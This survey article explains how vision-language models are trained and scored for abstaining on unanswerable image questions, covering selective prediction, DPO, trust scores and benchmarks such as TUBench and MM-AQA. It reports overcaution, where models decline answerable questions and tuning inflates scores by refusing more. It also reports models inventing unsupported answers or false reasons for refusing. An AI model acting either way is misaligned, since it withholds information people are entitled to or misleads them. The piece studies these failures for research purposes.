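# Training vision-language models to say that something is not visible or cannot be determined

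## When an image cannot support an answer

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read labels and answer questions about what a picture shows. Some of those questions can't be answered from the picture because the object is not there, or the detail is too small, too blurred or outside the frame. A model that declines to answer such a question *abstains*. Models seldom abstain after ordinary training, and since about 2018 researchers have been building datasets, tests and training methods to change that.

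A single photograph can show the main cases. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the open model LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* and tried it on a picture of an open refrigerator, which they also described in detail. The refrigerator holds, among other things, a box of strawberries with a small bag of baby carrots on top, a carton of milk, and a box of blueberries with one large and two small yogurts stacked on it. The large yogurt and one of the small ones, which is blueberry, are Fage. The description lists the other small yogurt's brand and flavour as unknown.

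| Question | What the photograph offers | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is on top of the strawberries? | The carrots are in view | A small bag of baby carrots. | I cannot tell from this image. |
| What is written on the birthday cake? | There is no cake | I see no birthday cake in this refrigerator. | "Happy Birthday", in blue icing. |
| What flavour is the other small yogurt? | A cup, but not its flavour | I can see the cup but cannot make out the flavour. | Strawberry. |
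| What brand is the blueberry yogurt? | Enough to identify it as Fage | Fage; or, from a model that does not recognise the brand, "I don't know this brand." | A guess at some other brand. |

The cake question is a *false-premise question*, because it assumes something untrue of the image. Liu and colleagues put the brand question to LLaVA and warned that it requires high-resolution input and broad knowledge. Given the same photograph, a stronger model should answer it and a weaker one should decline.

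The blue icing is part of an *object hallucination*, a description of an object that is not in the image. *Visual hallucination* is the wider term and also covers invented attributes, relations, counts and text. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines it as deceptive or inaccurate visual content, while *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as content that the visual input does not support. If the unknown cup did hold strawberry yogurt, the guess would be accurate but still unsupported. The second definition is better for teaching abstention because it counts a lucky guess as a hallucination.

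### From pixels to words

LLaVA has a simple design, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents as a minimal template for building a visual assistant around a language model. A vision encoder $g$ (in LLaVA, a pretrained network called CLIP) turns the image $X_v$ into a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A small projector, in the first version a single matrix $W$, converts each of these into a vector of the same length as the ones that represent words inside the language model:

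$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The language model receives these "visual tokens" in one sequence with the tokens of the question. It then produces the answer token by token, each time computing a probability for the next token given the image, the question and the answer so far. For an answer of $L$ tokens to a single question $X_q$, the probability of the whole is

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x_i \mid X_v, X_q, x_{<i})$$

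where $\theta$ stands for the model's trainable parameters. No separate step checks whether the visual tokens contain the evidence for a claim. "I see no birthday cake" and "Happy Birthday" are two possible continuations, and training decides which has the higher probability.

### Why models answer anyway

That training consists almost entirely of answered questions. Liu and colleagues made LLaVA's 158,000 instruction samples by giving a text-only GPT model the captions and object positions of a photograph and asking it to write dialogues and descriptions. Their prompt for the dialogues reads "Only include questions that have definite answers", and it permits only questions about content that is visible or that one can confidently determine is absent. It also excludes questions about uncertain details. The data could therefore include a question about whether there is a dog, with the answer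 "no", but not a question about the unknown yogurt. One of the worked examples they supplied does contain an uncertain case. When asked whether a skier is skiing cross-country or downhill, the assistant replies that the photo does not settle it, then argues for cross-country anyway.

Cha and colleagues make the same complaint about visual question answering (VQA) in general, where models "typically learn from true positives only". They collected questions from VQAv2, a standard dataset, that human annotators had said they couldn't answer, and counted how often a model's reply indicated uncertainty. LLaVA-1.5 (7B) did so on 3.73% of them, Gemini Pro on 4.39% and GPT-4V on 41.97%. These early figures probably overstate the failure, because a question was included if even one annotator's answer contained a phrase such as "don't know", even if the others agreed on an answer. One example in the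 paper, about whether a bird is female, has six answers of "yes" and one "I don't know". Still, later models do little better on a test with stricter filtering. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found that when the prompt contained only the image and the question, eight open models declined an average of 11.4% of unanswerable questions, and three closed models 16.3%.

When an image doesn't contain the answer, the language model can still supply a plausible one from *language priors*, the regularities it has learned from text about what usually goes with what. Liu and colleagues give an example from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, in which the question asks whether the rocking chair in an image is made of wood or silk. Text-only GPT-4 correctly chose wood, on the grounds that rocking chairs are typically sturdy. LLaVA, which had the image, concluded that the back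 and seat were silk and chose silk. Priors of this kind help a model answer ordinary questions correctly, so training on those questions does little to reduce its reliance on priors.

LLaVA's failure on the refrigerator photograph is less clear-cut. The model answered "yes" when asked whether the refrigerator contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. Liu and colleagues, who take the correct answer to be no, suggest that the model sometimes perceives an image as a "bag of patches" and had combined the yogurt with the strawberries. A prior that strawberries and yogurt go together would produce the same reply, and one example is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Their own description also leaves the flavour of one cup unknown, and on that description the picture supports neither "yes" nor "no".

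He and Chen hypothesise that instruction tuning and preference training both reinforce responses that produce content, making the model more likely to answer even when its internal state indicates that the evidence is insufficient. They do not test this by varying the training. Accuracy scores also favour answering. On ScienceQA, text-only GPT-4 failed a substantial number of questions simply because it reported, correctly, that it lacked an image or plot.

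### Two reasons to decline

The model should respond similarly to the unknown yogurt and the unrecognised brand, but for different reasons. The yogurt image lacks the evidence needed to answer. The brand image contains that evidence, but the model lacks the perception or knowledge to use it. In *Drawing the Line*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call these two limits the extrinsic and intrinsic information boundaries and base a training method on them.

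The difference affects how the training data can be labeled. A person can look at the refrigerator and see that it contains no cake, and that label holds for every model. Finding out whether a given model can name the yogurt requires testing that model, and the label goes out of date when the model improves.

Datasets often mix the two. Cha and colleagues sort their questions into four groups by the annotators' wording:

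- "unanswerable", where nobody could know, such as a stranger's occupation;
- "false questions" about things that are not there, such as the colour of an absent bird;
- "not sure", for ambiguous cases;
- "don't know", where a person may not know but a machine might, such as which city a scene shows.

In the last group, the annotator's ignorance is not evidence that the photograph lacks the answer. A model that learns to decline all such questions will also decline to name cities it can recognise. Resolution can cause the opposite problem. The encoder may lose lettering that a person can read in the original file, so the language model never receives it.

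### From blind photographers to selective answering

Early VQA datasets assumed that questions had answers. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) notes that researchers who wanted irrelevant or unanswerable questions had to add them deliberately. The exception was VizWiz, a phone application released in 2011 that let blind people take a picture and record a spoken question about it. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) made a dataset from more than 31,000 of these questions, with ten crowdsourced answers each. They told the crowd workers to write "unsuitable image" if the picture quality was too poor to answer the question, and "unanswerable" if the picture did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half the answers were one of these two labels. People had asked for an expiration date that was not in the shot, or for the temperature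 setting of an oven, and they had no way to check the framing, the focus or whether a finger covered the lens.

VizWiz thus gave the field unanswerable questions that arose naturally. When Gurari and colleagues tested how well software could identify them, it reached an average precision of 64 from the image alone and 71.7 from the image and question together. Photo quality provided much of the signal. Questions about a plausible but absent object in a sharp picture are a different problem, and VizWiz is less useful for studying them.

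Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, started from the model's errors instead. They argued that a VQA model should abstain rather than answer incorrectly, particularly for users with visual impairments, who may be unable to verify the reply. Their framework is *selective prediction*. A model $f$ always produces an answer, a second function $g'$ estimates how likely that answer is to be correct, and the system withholds the answer if the estimate falls below a threshold $\gamma$:

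$$h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g'(x) \ge \gamma \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, and *risk* is the error rate on those answers. Raising the confidence threshold normally lowers both. The best models that Whitehead and colleagues tested reached over 70% accuracy on VQAv2, but when they used their own output probabilities to estimate confidence, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions at a risk of 1%. For one model, using a separate small network to estimate correctness from the image, question and answer raised coverage from 6.8% to 15.6% at the same risk.

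A threshold can withhold most of a model's correct answers. In *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024) tested BLIP-2 on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, and required it to be right on at least 90% of the questions it answered. The model answered about 4% of the questions and withheld 94% of the answers it had got right. A threshold also gives the user no reason for a withheld answer, such as whether the image has no cake or the model doesn't recognize a brand. A model trained to abstain can write in its reply that there is no cake.

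Abstention also differs from *safety refusal*, in which a model declines a request because it treats it as harmful. Both may begin with the same apology, so Suresh and colleagues sort refusals by the reason given (evidence, safety or none). They point out that a refusal alone does not show that the model recognised that evidence was missing.

### Training on targets and on pairs

Two training methods recur in this field. One is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which continues a model's training on inputs paired with target responses and raises the probability of each response token by token. LLaVA's training computes the loss only on the tokens of the assistant's reply. If the target is "I see no birthday cake in this refrigerator", SFT makes that sentence more likely after that image and question. A reply that invents icing for the cake loses probability only along with every other possible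 reply.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the wrong reply as well. Each training item holds an input $x$ (here an image and a question), a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. For any response $y$, let $s(y)$ be the gap between its log-probability under the model in training and under a reference model:

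$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w) - s(y_l))\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken from a preceding round of SFT. The term $s(y_w)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the preferred response is under $\pi_\theta$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $s(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected response. The loss scales the difference between them by $\beta$, passes it through the logistic function $\sigma$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and averages the result over the training pairs. It falls as $s(y_w)$ increases relative to $s(y_l)$.

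At the start, the two models are identical, so $s$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of "I see no birthday cake" and halves the probability of the response about blue icing. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for that pair drops to about 0.63.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the language model to score well on it without moving far from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ penalizes moving away more heavily. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a response's reward can be written as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the input. That term cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same input, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Its updates are largest for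 pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. The choice of pairs matters just as much. For the question about the strawberries, "a small bag of baby carrots" has to be the preferred response and "I cannot tell" the rejected one. If every pair favours declining, nothing in the data discourages the model from declining every question.

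## How to score answers, refusals and errors

A preference pair ranks two responses but does not show how much better one is than the other. Anyone who trains a model to abstain has to first decide how much a refusal is worth relative to a correct answer and an error.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns $r$ and an error costs $c$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average and declining earns $r$. Answering pays when

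$$p - (1-p)c > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{r + c}{1 + c}$$

With $r = 0$, the threshold is 0.5 when $c = 1$ and 0.8 when $c = 4$. A model that has a 60% chance of being right about the strawberry yogurt should name the flavour when $c = 1$ and decline when $c = 4$. The higher value would suit an asker who is allergic to strawberries. Plain accuracy sets both $r$ and $c$ to zero, which makes the threshold zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

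Whitehead and colleagues based their Effective Reliability metric on this scheme, with $r = 0$ and an adjustable $c$. An answer that matches only a few annotators earns partial credit, and the penalty applies only to answers that match none. They scored CLIP-ViL, a VQA model of that period, with $c$ at 1, 10 and 100, for which the formula gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.91 and 0.99. With a separate network estimating whether each answer was correct, the system answered 79%, 40% and 11% of the questions, respectively. Without the option to abstain, CLIP-ViL's score was 47.7, −153 and −2,163, out of a maximum of 100.

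Whitehead and colleagues chose the cut-offs that scored best on a validation set instead of calculating them from the formula. This was sensible because the formula requires the true probability that an answer is right, and a model's confidence often differs from that probability.

### The trust score

Wang and colleagues fix the prices at $r = 0$ and $c = 1$. If Acc is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and RefR the share it declines, the errors make up the remaining $1 - \text{Acc} - \text{RefR}$. Subtracting them from the correct answers gives the trust score:

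$$S_{\text{trust}} = 2 \cdot \text{Acc} + \text{RefR} - 1$$

In an invented test of 100 questions, half are unanswerable. One model, the guesser, answers everything and gets 45 of the 50 answerable questions right. A more careful model gets 36 of them right and 2 wrong, and declines the other 12. It declines 30 of the unanswerable questions and makes up answers to the other 20. The guesser scores 0.90 + 0 − 1 = −0.10. The careful model scores higher, at 0.72 + 0.42 − 1 = 0.14, despite giving fewer correct answers.

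A model that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 0, which also beats the guesser, even though the guesser was right on 90% of the questions that had an answer. It beats any model that never refuses and is right less than half the time, and each unanswerable question in the test makes it harder for such a model to reach half. This ranking is fair if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good. But a developer who optimises for it can raise a weak model's score just by making the model refuse more often. On MMMU, a college-level test, Wang and colleagues' tuning raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from −30.60 to 0.11 (on a scale of −100 to 100), while its correct answers fell from 34.70% to 15.22%.

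### Counting refusals separately

The trust score gives every refusal 0, whether or not the image held the answer. Separate counts for answerable and unanswerable questions bring out the difference. Here they are for the two invented models and for one that always declines:

| Measure | Definition | Guesser | Careful model | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention recall | Share of unanswerable questions declined | 0% | 60% | 100% |
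| Abstention precision | Share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions | undefined | 71% | 50% |
| Abstention F1 | Harmonic mean of abstention precision and recall | 0% | 65% | 67% |
| False abstention rate | Share of answerable questions declined | 0% | 24% | 100% |
| Coverage | Share of all questions answered | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| Risk | Share of given answers that are wrong | 55% | 38% | undefined |

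The model that always declines has the best F1. Real models that decline too often can also score higher than more accurate ones. He and Chen asked models directly whether each question could be answered from the image, on a test where half the questions were unanswerable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher abstention F1 than Qwen2.5-VL-3B (75.8% against 73.4%), but it wrongly judged 61.6% of the answerable questions unanswerable, compared with 18.7% for Qwen. Evaluations should therefore report the false abstention rate alongside F1.

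*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests text-only language models, focuses on recall because the models it covers generally had high precision. This is reasonable for models that rarely decline to answer, but recall alone is a poor measure after abstention training, which can raise it by making the model refuse more often on all questions, including answerable ones.

Some scores combine results on answerable and unanswerable questions so that a model can't do well by always answering or always declining. *Dr. No* (2026) uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and correct abstention on unanswerable ones. The careful model gets 65%, and both the guesser and the model that always declines get zero. *Paired scoring* is stricter. Each answerable question has an unanswerable counterpart, and the model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and declines the second. *Dr.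 No* uses such a score, *dual accuracy*, for MM-UPD, a benchmark built from such pairs. If the 100 invented questions formed 50 pairs, the careful model could have handled anywhere from 16 to 30 pairs correctly with the same separate totals.

*Lost in Contrast* (2026) defines *decision utility* as the number of correct answers and supported refusals divided by the number of questions. Errors and unnecessary refusals both score zero, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds the chance that the question is unanswerable. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right should answer a question that has a 20% chance of being unanswerable, even though it will be wrong 70% of the time. That is hard to defend when the asker can't check the answer.

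Coverage and risk can be reported without choosing a penalty for wrong answers, which is useful when the same model will serve different people. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), raising the confidence cut-off on a set of 300 questions reduced coverage from 98.7% to 63.7% and risk from 23.6% to 9.4%. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer $-c$ and a refusal 0, both settings score about 0.52 points per question when $c = 1$. When $c = 4$, the lower cut-off scores −0.18 and the higher one 0.34.

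The names of these measures vary between papers. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses a version of abstention recall that also falls when a model gets an answerable question wrong. *Twin Worlds* (2026) computes F1 on correct answers instead of refusals, which would give 60% to the guesser, 67% to the careful model and zero to the model that always declines.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the false abstention rate the "over-abstention rate". Strictly, that term covers only questions the model could have answered correctly. If the careful model is the guesser after training, at least 7 of its 12 false abstentions must have replaced correct answers, but some of the others may have prevented errors.

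### Weighting answers by confidence

The counts above treat confident and hesitant errors alike. Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, object that accuracy and F1 ignore confidence, and that risk and coverage only register whether it passes a threshold. *Expected calibration error*, the gap between a model's confidence and its actual success rate, takes confidence into account but doesn't reward being right more often. A model that is right 30% of the time and always 30% confident has no calibration error, even though most of its answers are wrong.

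Their *confidence-weighted accuracy* starts with a judge model that gives each reply a correctness score $s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. A refusal is correct if the question is unanswerable. To obtain a confidence $P$, they ask the model under test whether its own answer is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Each reply then earns

$$\begin{cases} s \cdot P & \text{if } s > 0 \\ -P & \text{if } s = 0 \end{cases}$$

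A fully correct reply at 0.9 confidence earns 0.9. An error loses 0.9 at that confidence, but only 0.2 at 0.2 confidence. GPT-4V has no score under this rule because Chandu and colleagues had no access to its confidence.

On the test by Chandu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an accuracy of 47.46% but a confidence-weighted accuracy of only 0.47%. Qwen-VL-Chat had a higher plain accuracy than LLaVA-1.6-7B (63.87% to 54.07%) but a lower confidence-weighted accuracy (13.45% to 20.47%). Chandu and colleagues conclude that models with such gaps between the two scores are too confident in their errors or not confident enough in their correct answers, and plain accuracy shows neither fault.

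The fall from 47.46 to 0.47 is less damning than it looks, though, because errors now subtract points. A model that is right slightly less than half the time scores near zero even if it has the same confidence in every answer. The metric also doesn't reward honest confidence. If replies are either right or wrong, a reply with probability $p$ of being right and reported confidence $P$ scores $(2p - 1)P$ on average. The best policy is therefore to report full confidence when $p$ is above 0.5 and none when it is below, which is the same threshold as in the trust score.

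### The reason given for declining

A model can be right to decline a question but give the wrong reason, so He and Chen report two figures. *Action accuracy* is the share of questions on which the model answers or declines as it should. *Content accuracy* also requires the answer to be correct or, for an unanswerable question, the explanation to identify the missing evidence.

One method tested, LVLM-LP, uses a small classifier that takes the scores for the model's first output token and predicts whether the question is answerable. If it predicts that the question is unanswerable, the reply begins with the fixed words "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and the model completes the sentence. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this gave an action accuracy of 81.33% but a content accuracy of only 26.00%, compared with the unmodified model's content accuracy of 30.00%. High action accuracy is therefore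 little guarantee that the answer or explanation is correct. The figures don't show how many explanations were false, because content accuracy pools wrong answers with wrong explanations.

The asker may act on the model's explanation for why it can't answer. The categories of missing evidence in He and Chen include details that are too small, hidden or outside the frame, and each calls for a different remedy. If a model gives blur as the reason when a yogurt's label is facing the wall, the asker will take a sharper photograph of the same side, and the label still won't be visible.

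Training data can teach a model to give false reasons for refusing. Wang and colleagues took their target refusals from one list of stock sentences, whether the image lacked the needed information or the model was unable to answer. The list includes "Sorry, this question is outside my area of expertise", which is a false reason when the question is about a cake that is not in the image. They acknowledge that unexplained refusals may confuse or dissatisfy users.

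A refusal can also contain an error. If the question is what brand the milk is, and the model replies "There is no milk in this refrigerator" when a milk carton is visible, the reply is false and should receive the penalty $c$ like any other error.

### Recognising a refusal

All these scores depend on which replies count as refusals. The simplest way to decide is *keyword matching*, which searches for phrases such as "I don't know" or "cannot determine". It is fast and gives the same result every time, but it misses "I see no birthday cake" unless someone has added that wording to the list. It also counts "I cannot determine the flavour, but it is probably strawberry" as a refusal. That reply is a *mixed response*, which contains refusal language and also attempts an answer.

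A language model used as a judge can read the whole reply. *AbstentionBench* gives its judge the question and the response and asks for a yes or no. Chandu and colleagues point out that a model may decline by asking a follow-up question or offering a reasonable guess, so their judge decides whether a reply amounts to "I don't know" before comparing it with the reference answer.

Wang and colleagues measured how much a judge helped with a related task, deciding whether answers were correct. On 200 replies, string matching agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.749. When Llama 2 13B re-examined the replies that string matching had marked wrong, kappa rose to 0.885. The judge could recognise, for instance, that "England" and "the United Kingdom" were meant as the same answer. This is only indirect evidence about refusals, but their wording also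 varies, so keyword lists probably have similar trouble with them.

A judge that can only answer yes or no has to put a mixed response into one category, and changing the judge can change the scores. In He and Chen's direct-answering tests, Qwen3.6-27B classified its own replies as well as those of the ten other models. A careful evaluation would give mixed responses their own category and check the judge against human labels on a sample that includes such responses.

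### Which refusals help the asker

The table ranks five kinds of accurate refusal from least to most useful, with examples from the refrigerator photograph.

| Kind of refusal | Example | What the asker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | I don't know. | Protection from a false answer |
| Naming the missing evidence | I can see the cup but cannot make out the flavour. | Knowledge of what is missing |
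| Correcting the premise | I see no birthday cake in this refrigerator. | A mistaken belief put right |
| Answering the visible part | The large yogurt is Fage; I cannot make out the small one's flavour. | Some of the information requested |
| Asking for another photograph | Please turn the cup so that its label faces the camera. | A way to get the full answer |

The order is a judgement that depends on the situation. Asking for another photograph helps a person standing at the refrigerator, but not when the picture was taken last year. For the cake, correcting the premise is the best reply available. A judge may classify a reply that answers only the visible part as mixed, but the image supports that part of the answer, whereas "probably strawberry" is a guess.

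These differences affect how a response should score when it doesn't answer the question. If a request for another photograph usually leads to the answer, it should score more than the zero points of a bare refusal. With a score of $r = 0.4$ for the request and a penalty of $c = 1$ for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so a guess of "strawberry" with a 60% chance of being right has a lower expected score than the request.

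## How tests of unanswerable visual questions are built

Someone must sort the questions into answerable and unanswerable before any of these scores can be computed. A person can do this by eye for a few questions, but a benchmark needs thousands, and people who invent unanswerable questions tend to write poor ones. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *UNK-VQA*, point out that annotators can simply ask about something irrelevant to the image, which makes the question easy to recognise as unanswerable. Many benchmark builders therefore start with a question that an image does answer and make it unanswerable by editing the image, the question or the list of possible answers. These edits can leave traces, though, and a model may learn to recognise those instead of checking the evidence.

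### Editing an existing image or question

Guo and colleagues started from VQAv2. They dropped the yes/no questions, because reversing the meaning of such a question often just turns a "yes" into a "no". They then made five kinds of edit:

- *Word replacement* swaps a noun for a related one, so that a question about a bridge becomes a question about a tunnel.
- *Negation* adds or removes a "not", which often leaves a question with countless right answers.
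- *Image replacement* picks a similar picture that lacks the objects named in the question and answer. A photograph of a cat in a bathroom gives way to another with much the same content.
- *Masking* blacks out the object that the question is about.
- *Copy-move* covers that object with a patch from elsewhere in the picture, such as a piece of floor.

A language model then discarded rewritten questions that read much less naturally than the originals.

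Editing an image doesn't guarantee that the question becomes unanswerable. If a copy-move put a patch of empty shelf over the carrots in the refrigerator photograph, a viewer asked what is on top of the strawberries could reasonably answer "nothing". Guo and colleagues therefore hired more than 4,000 crowd workers to label the edited items. At least three workers labeled each item, and the majority vote decided the label. This produced about 10,000 items, a little under half of them still answerable. The workers' most common reason for calling a question unanswerable was that the question was unclear. A model that answers an unclear question is making a different mistake from one that describes an object missing from the image.

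Early models were bad at judging whether questions in the set were answerable. The best open model, a 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, was right 54.82% of the time, and GPT-4V was right on 58 of 100 sampled questions. In a later test by He and Chen, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 52.44%. About 54% of the questions in their copy of the data are unanswerable, so replying "unanswerable" every time would have scored slightly higher.

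UNK-VQA also has a training split of about 7,000 items. Fine-tuning on it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.6-13B on open-ended questions from 21.53% to 52.49%. It lowered the accuracy of older models on the original VQAv2 questions, from 77.41% to 74.41% for BLIP and from 71.35% to 61.50% for the smaller LXMERT. Guo and colleagues did not include LLaVA in that comparison.

### Changing the options or swapping the picture

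MM-UPD, which Miyai and colleagues built in 2024 from the multiple-choice test MMBench, has three settings. Suppose the question is "What is on top of the strawberries?" and the options are baby carrots, grapes, eggs and cheese.

| Setting | The edit | Does the picture still answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Right option removed | The options are now grapes, eggs and cheese | Yes, but no option matches |
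| Unrelated options | The options are now a bicycle, a tram, a lorry and a boat | Yes, but no option fits the question |
| Wrong image | The picture now shows a street | No |

In the first two settings, a model that ignores the options and replies "baby carrots" has described the photograph correctly. These items test whether a model will reject a list that lacks the correct answer, which has little to do with missing visual evidence. Only the third setting produces questions that can't be answered from the picture.

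Unanswerable questions made by pairing a question with a different image may be too easy. *TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 50 unanswerable questions that annotators had written for particular photographs. GPT-4o recognised 60% of them as unanswerable with the original photographs, 98% with random replacements, and 88% with replacements chosen by hand to resemble the originals. If a question asks about a television, its absence is easy to notice in a picture of a street, and apparently not much harder to notice in a picture of another living room. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the three other models tested also did better with both kinds of replacement than with the original photographs.

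### Hiding the evidence

For the unanswerable questions in TUBench, He and colleagues kept the question closely related to the image but removed one thing that the answer depends on. The benchmark has 2,354 questions in four parts, and 1,151 of them are unanswerable.

The photograph part uses crowded scenes, each with at least 20 objects, from COCO, a standard image collection. He et al. call a question unanswerable if an average person couldn't answer it by looking at the picture. In one picture, five people are cutting a ribbon. Two wear black shoes and the other three people's shoes are out of sight, so a viewer can't tell whether all five wear black shoes. Someone who attended the ceremony might know, but the question is still unanswerable under this definition. Another question asks whether a cabinet contains any novels when the books' titles are too small to read.

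In the table part, one item asks whether the left or the centre midfielder took more shots. The left midfielder has 16 misses and 13 goals, and the centre midfielder has 1 miss and 19 goals, so the left midfielder took more, 29 to 20. The unanswerable version blanks out the centre midfielder's misses, so that player's total could be anything from 19 upwards. The geometry part instead keeps the diagram and deletes a condition from the question, after a check that the diagram doesn't supply it.

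The code part shows screenshots of short programs. One program prints either "Hello" or "World" depending on a random number between 0 and 10. Whether it prints "Hello" is unanswerable, but the answer is "no" when the question is whether it prints "hello" in lower case, and "yes" when the question is whether the probability of "Hello" is 90%. A model that declines whenever it sees a random function would get the last two questions wrong.

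Three independent reviewers with doctorates checked the code and photograph questions, and He and colleagues removed any that at least two reviewers rejected. Of the 28 models tested in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro was best at judging whether a question was answerable, with an average accuracy of 69.2%. The highest average F1 on unanswerable questions was 60.5%, below the 65.4% a model would get by calling every question unanswerable. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, averaged 64.7% when He and Chen tested it in 2026, with 78.5% on tables but only 52.7% on geometry.

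Accuracy depended heavily on why the image lacked the answer. On photographs, GPT-4o was right on 87.1% of questions about things the image gave no information on, such as whether a ceremony marked the opening of a school. Its accuracy was 50.0% when another object hid the evidence and 36.2% when the evidence lay outside the frame. In such cases, part of the object is often visible, and the models frequently failed to notice that the rest was missing.

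### Matching the edit to the question

An edit makes a question unanswerable only if it removes information needed for the answer. Blurring the diagram in a physics problem, for example, leaves the problem answerable if the text also states every quantity. To build the MM-AQA benchmark in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) classified each question and then chose an edit to suit its type.

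The choice of edit depends on the source of the question. Questions from the science and engineering parts of MMMU are edited according to how much they depend on the image. If the image is essential, the edit damages the image, and if it is mostly decorative, the edit changes the text. Questions about long documents are edited according to whether the evidence is sufficient. A classifier sorts them into seven types, such as counting and comparison, and the edit targets the evidence that each type needs. There are 22 edits in eight families. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer the resulting questions when the prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

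| Source | Family of edits | What the edit does | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | Missing visual information | Masks or crops out part of the image | 26.2% |
| MMMU | Occlusion | Blurs, darkens or covers the image | 43.3% |
| MMMU | Ambiguity | Adds a contradiction or drops a constraint | 45.8% |
| MMMU | Rewritten question | Asks for information that is unavailable | 78.5% |
| Documents | Contradiction | Adds a caption that conflicts with the page | 37.6% |
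| Documents | Impossible inference | Asks about a period the document doesn't cover | 64.8% |
| Documents | Corruption | Alters numbers or distorts a table column | 71.4% |
| Documents | Removal | Masks the evidence or hides a page | 86.4% |

Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models abstain when information is clearly missing, as with an absent page, but try to recover an answer when damaged evidence remains. The comparison is weaker for the contradiction family, because a model that relies on a table rather than a false caption may give the original, correct answer, which the benchmark counts as a failure to abstain.

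MM-AQA has 2,079 items, a little under half of them unanswerable. Two vision-language models checked every edited item. If both gave a justified answer, the pipeline rejected the edit and tried again, up to five times. If both called the item unanswerable, the pipeline accepted it, and if they disagreed, a person decided. Three annotators also reviewed 200 items from each source. This procedure removes faulty edits, but it can also remove unanswerable questions that both checkers mistakenly answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledge that the checkers belong to the same model family as models they later tested.

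With an ordinary prompt, the models rarely declined to answer. On the MMMU questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable items, Qwen2.5-32B-VL 4.0% and GPT-5 4.9%. On the documents, the rates were 17.0%, 3.6% and 2.0%, respectively. Adding a second agent to verify each answer raised Claude's rate on MMMU to 82.9% but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 60.7% to 38.2%.

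### Writing new questions

Editing existing items limits a test to the kinds of questions that people have already asked. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, had four models, including o1 and GPT-4o, write new questions instead. Their benchmark has 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, in four categories. The examples concern a picture of elephants by water:

- *Context dependent* (3,122 questions): why have the elephants gathered there?
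- *False premise* (2,623): a question that describes the scene as a snowy tundra in a blizzard.
- *Subjective or philosophical* (3,983): does the scene evoke the interconnectedness of all living beings?
- *Vague description* (2,430): a question about "the thing", with nothing to show which thing.

Only the first two categories are mainly about missing or contradicted evidence. The largest category asks for opinions, and it is far from clear that a model should decline to give them. A person who says that the elephants evoke interconnectedness hasn't invented anything about the picture. Most models declined fewer than 5% of the subjective questions, which lowers their overall scores but provides little evidence of how well they perceive images.

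The filtering also affects how to read the scores. Zhu and colleagues gave the candidate questions to five strong models and kept only those that at least three tried to answer. The 28 models in the main test then declined 21.3% of the questions on average, from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. The five filter models included QVQ, Llama, o1 and GPT-4o. Because the filter favored questions that models tend to answer, the average probably understates how often the same models decline unanswerable questions in general. MM-AQA's check biases scores in the opposite direction because it discards questions that both checkers answer.

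People checked a small part of the set, 100 questions on 25 images. In a separate check of the scoring, human annotators agreed with the model judges on 91.43% of judgements.

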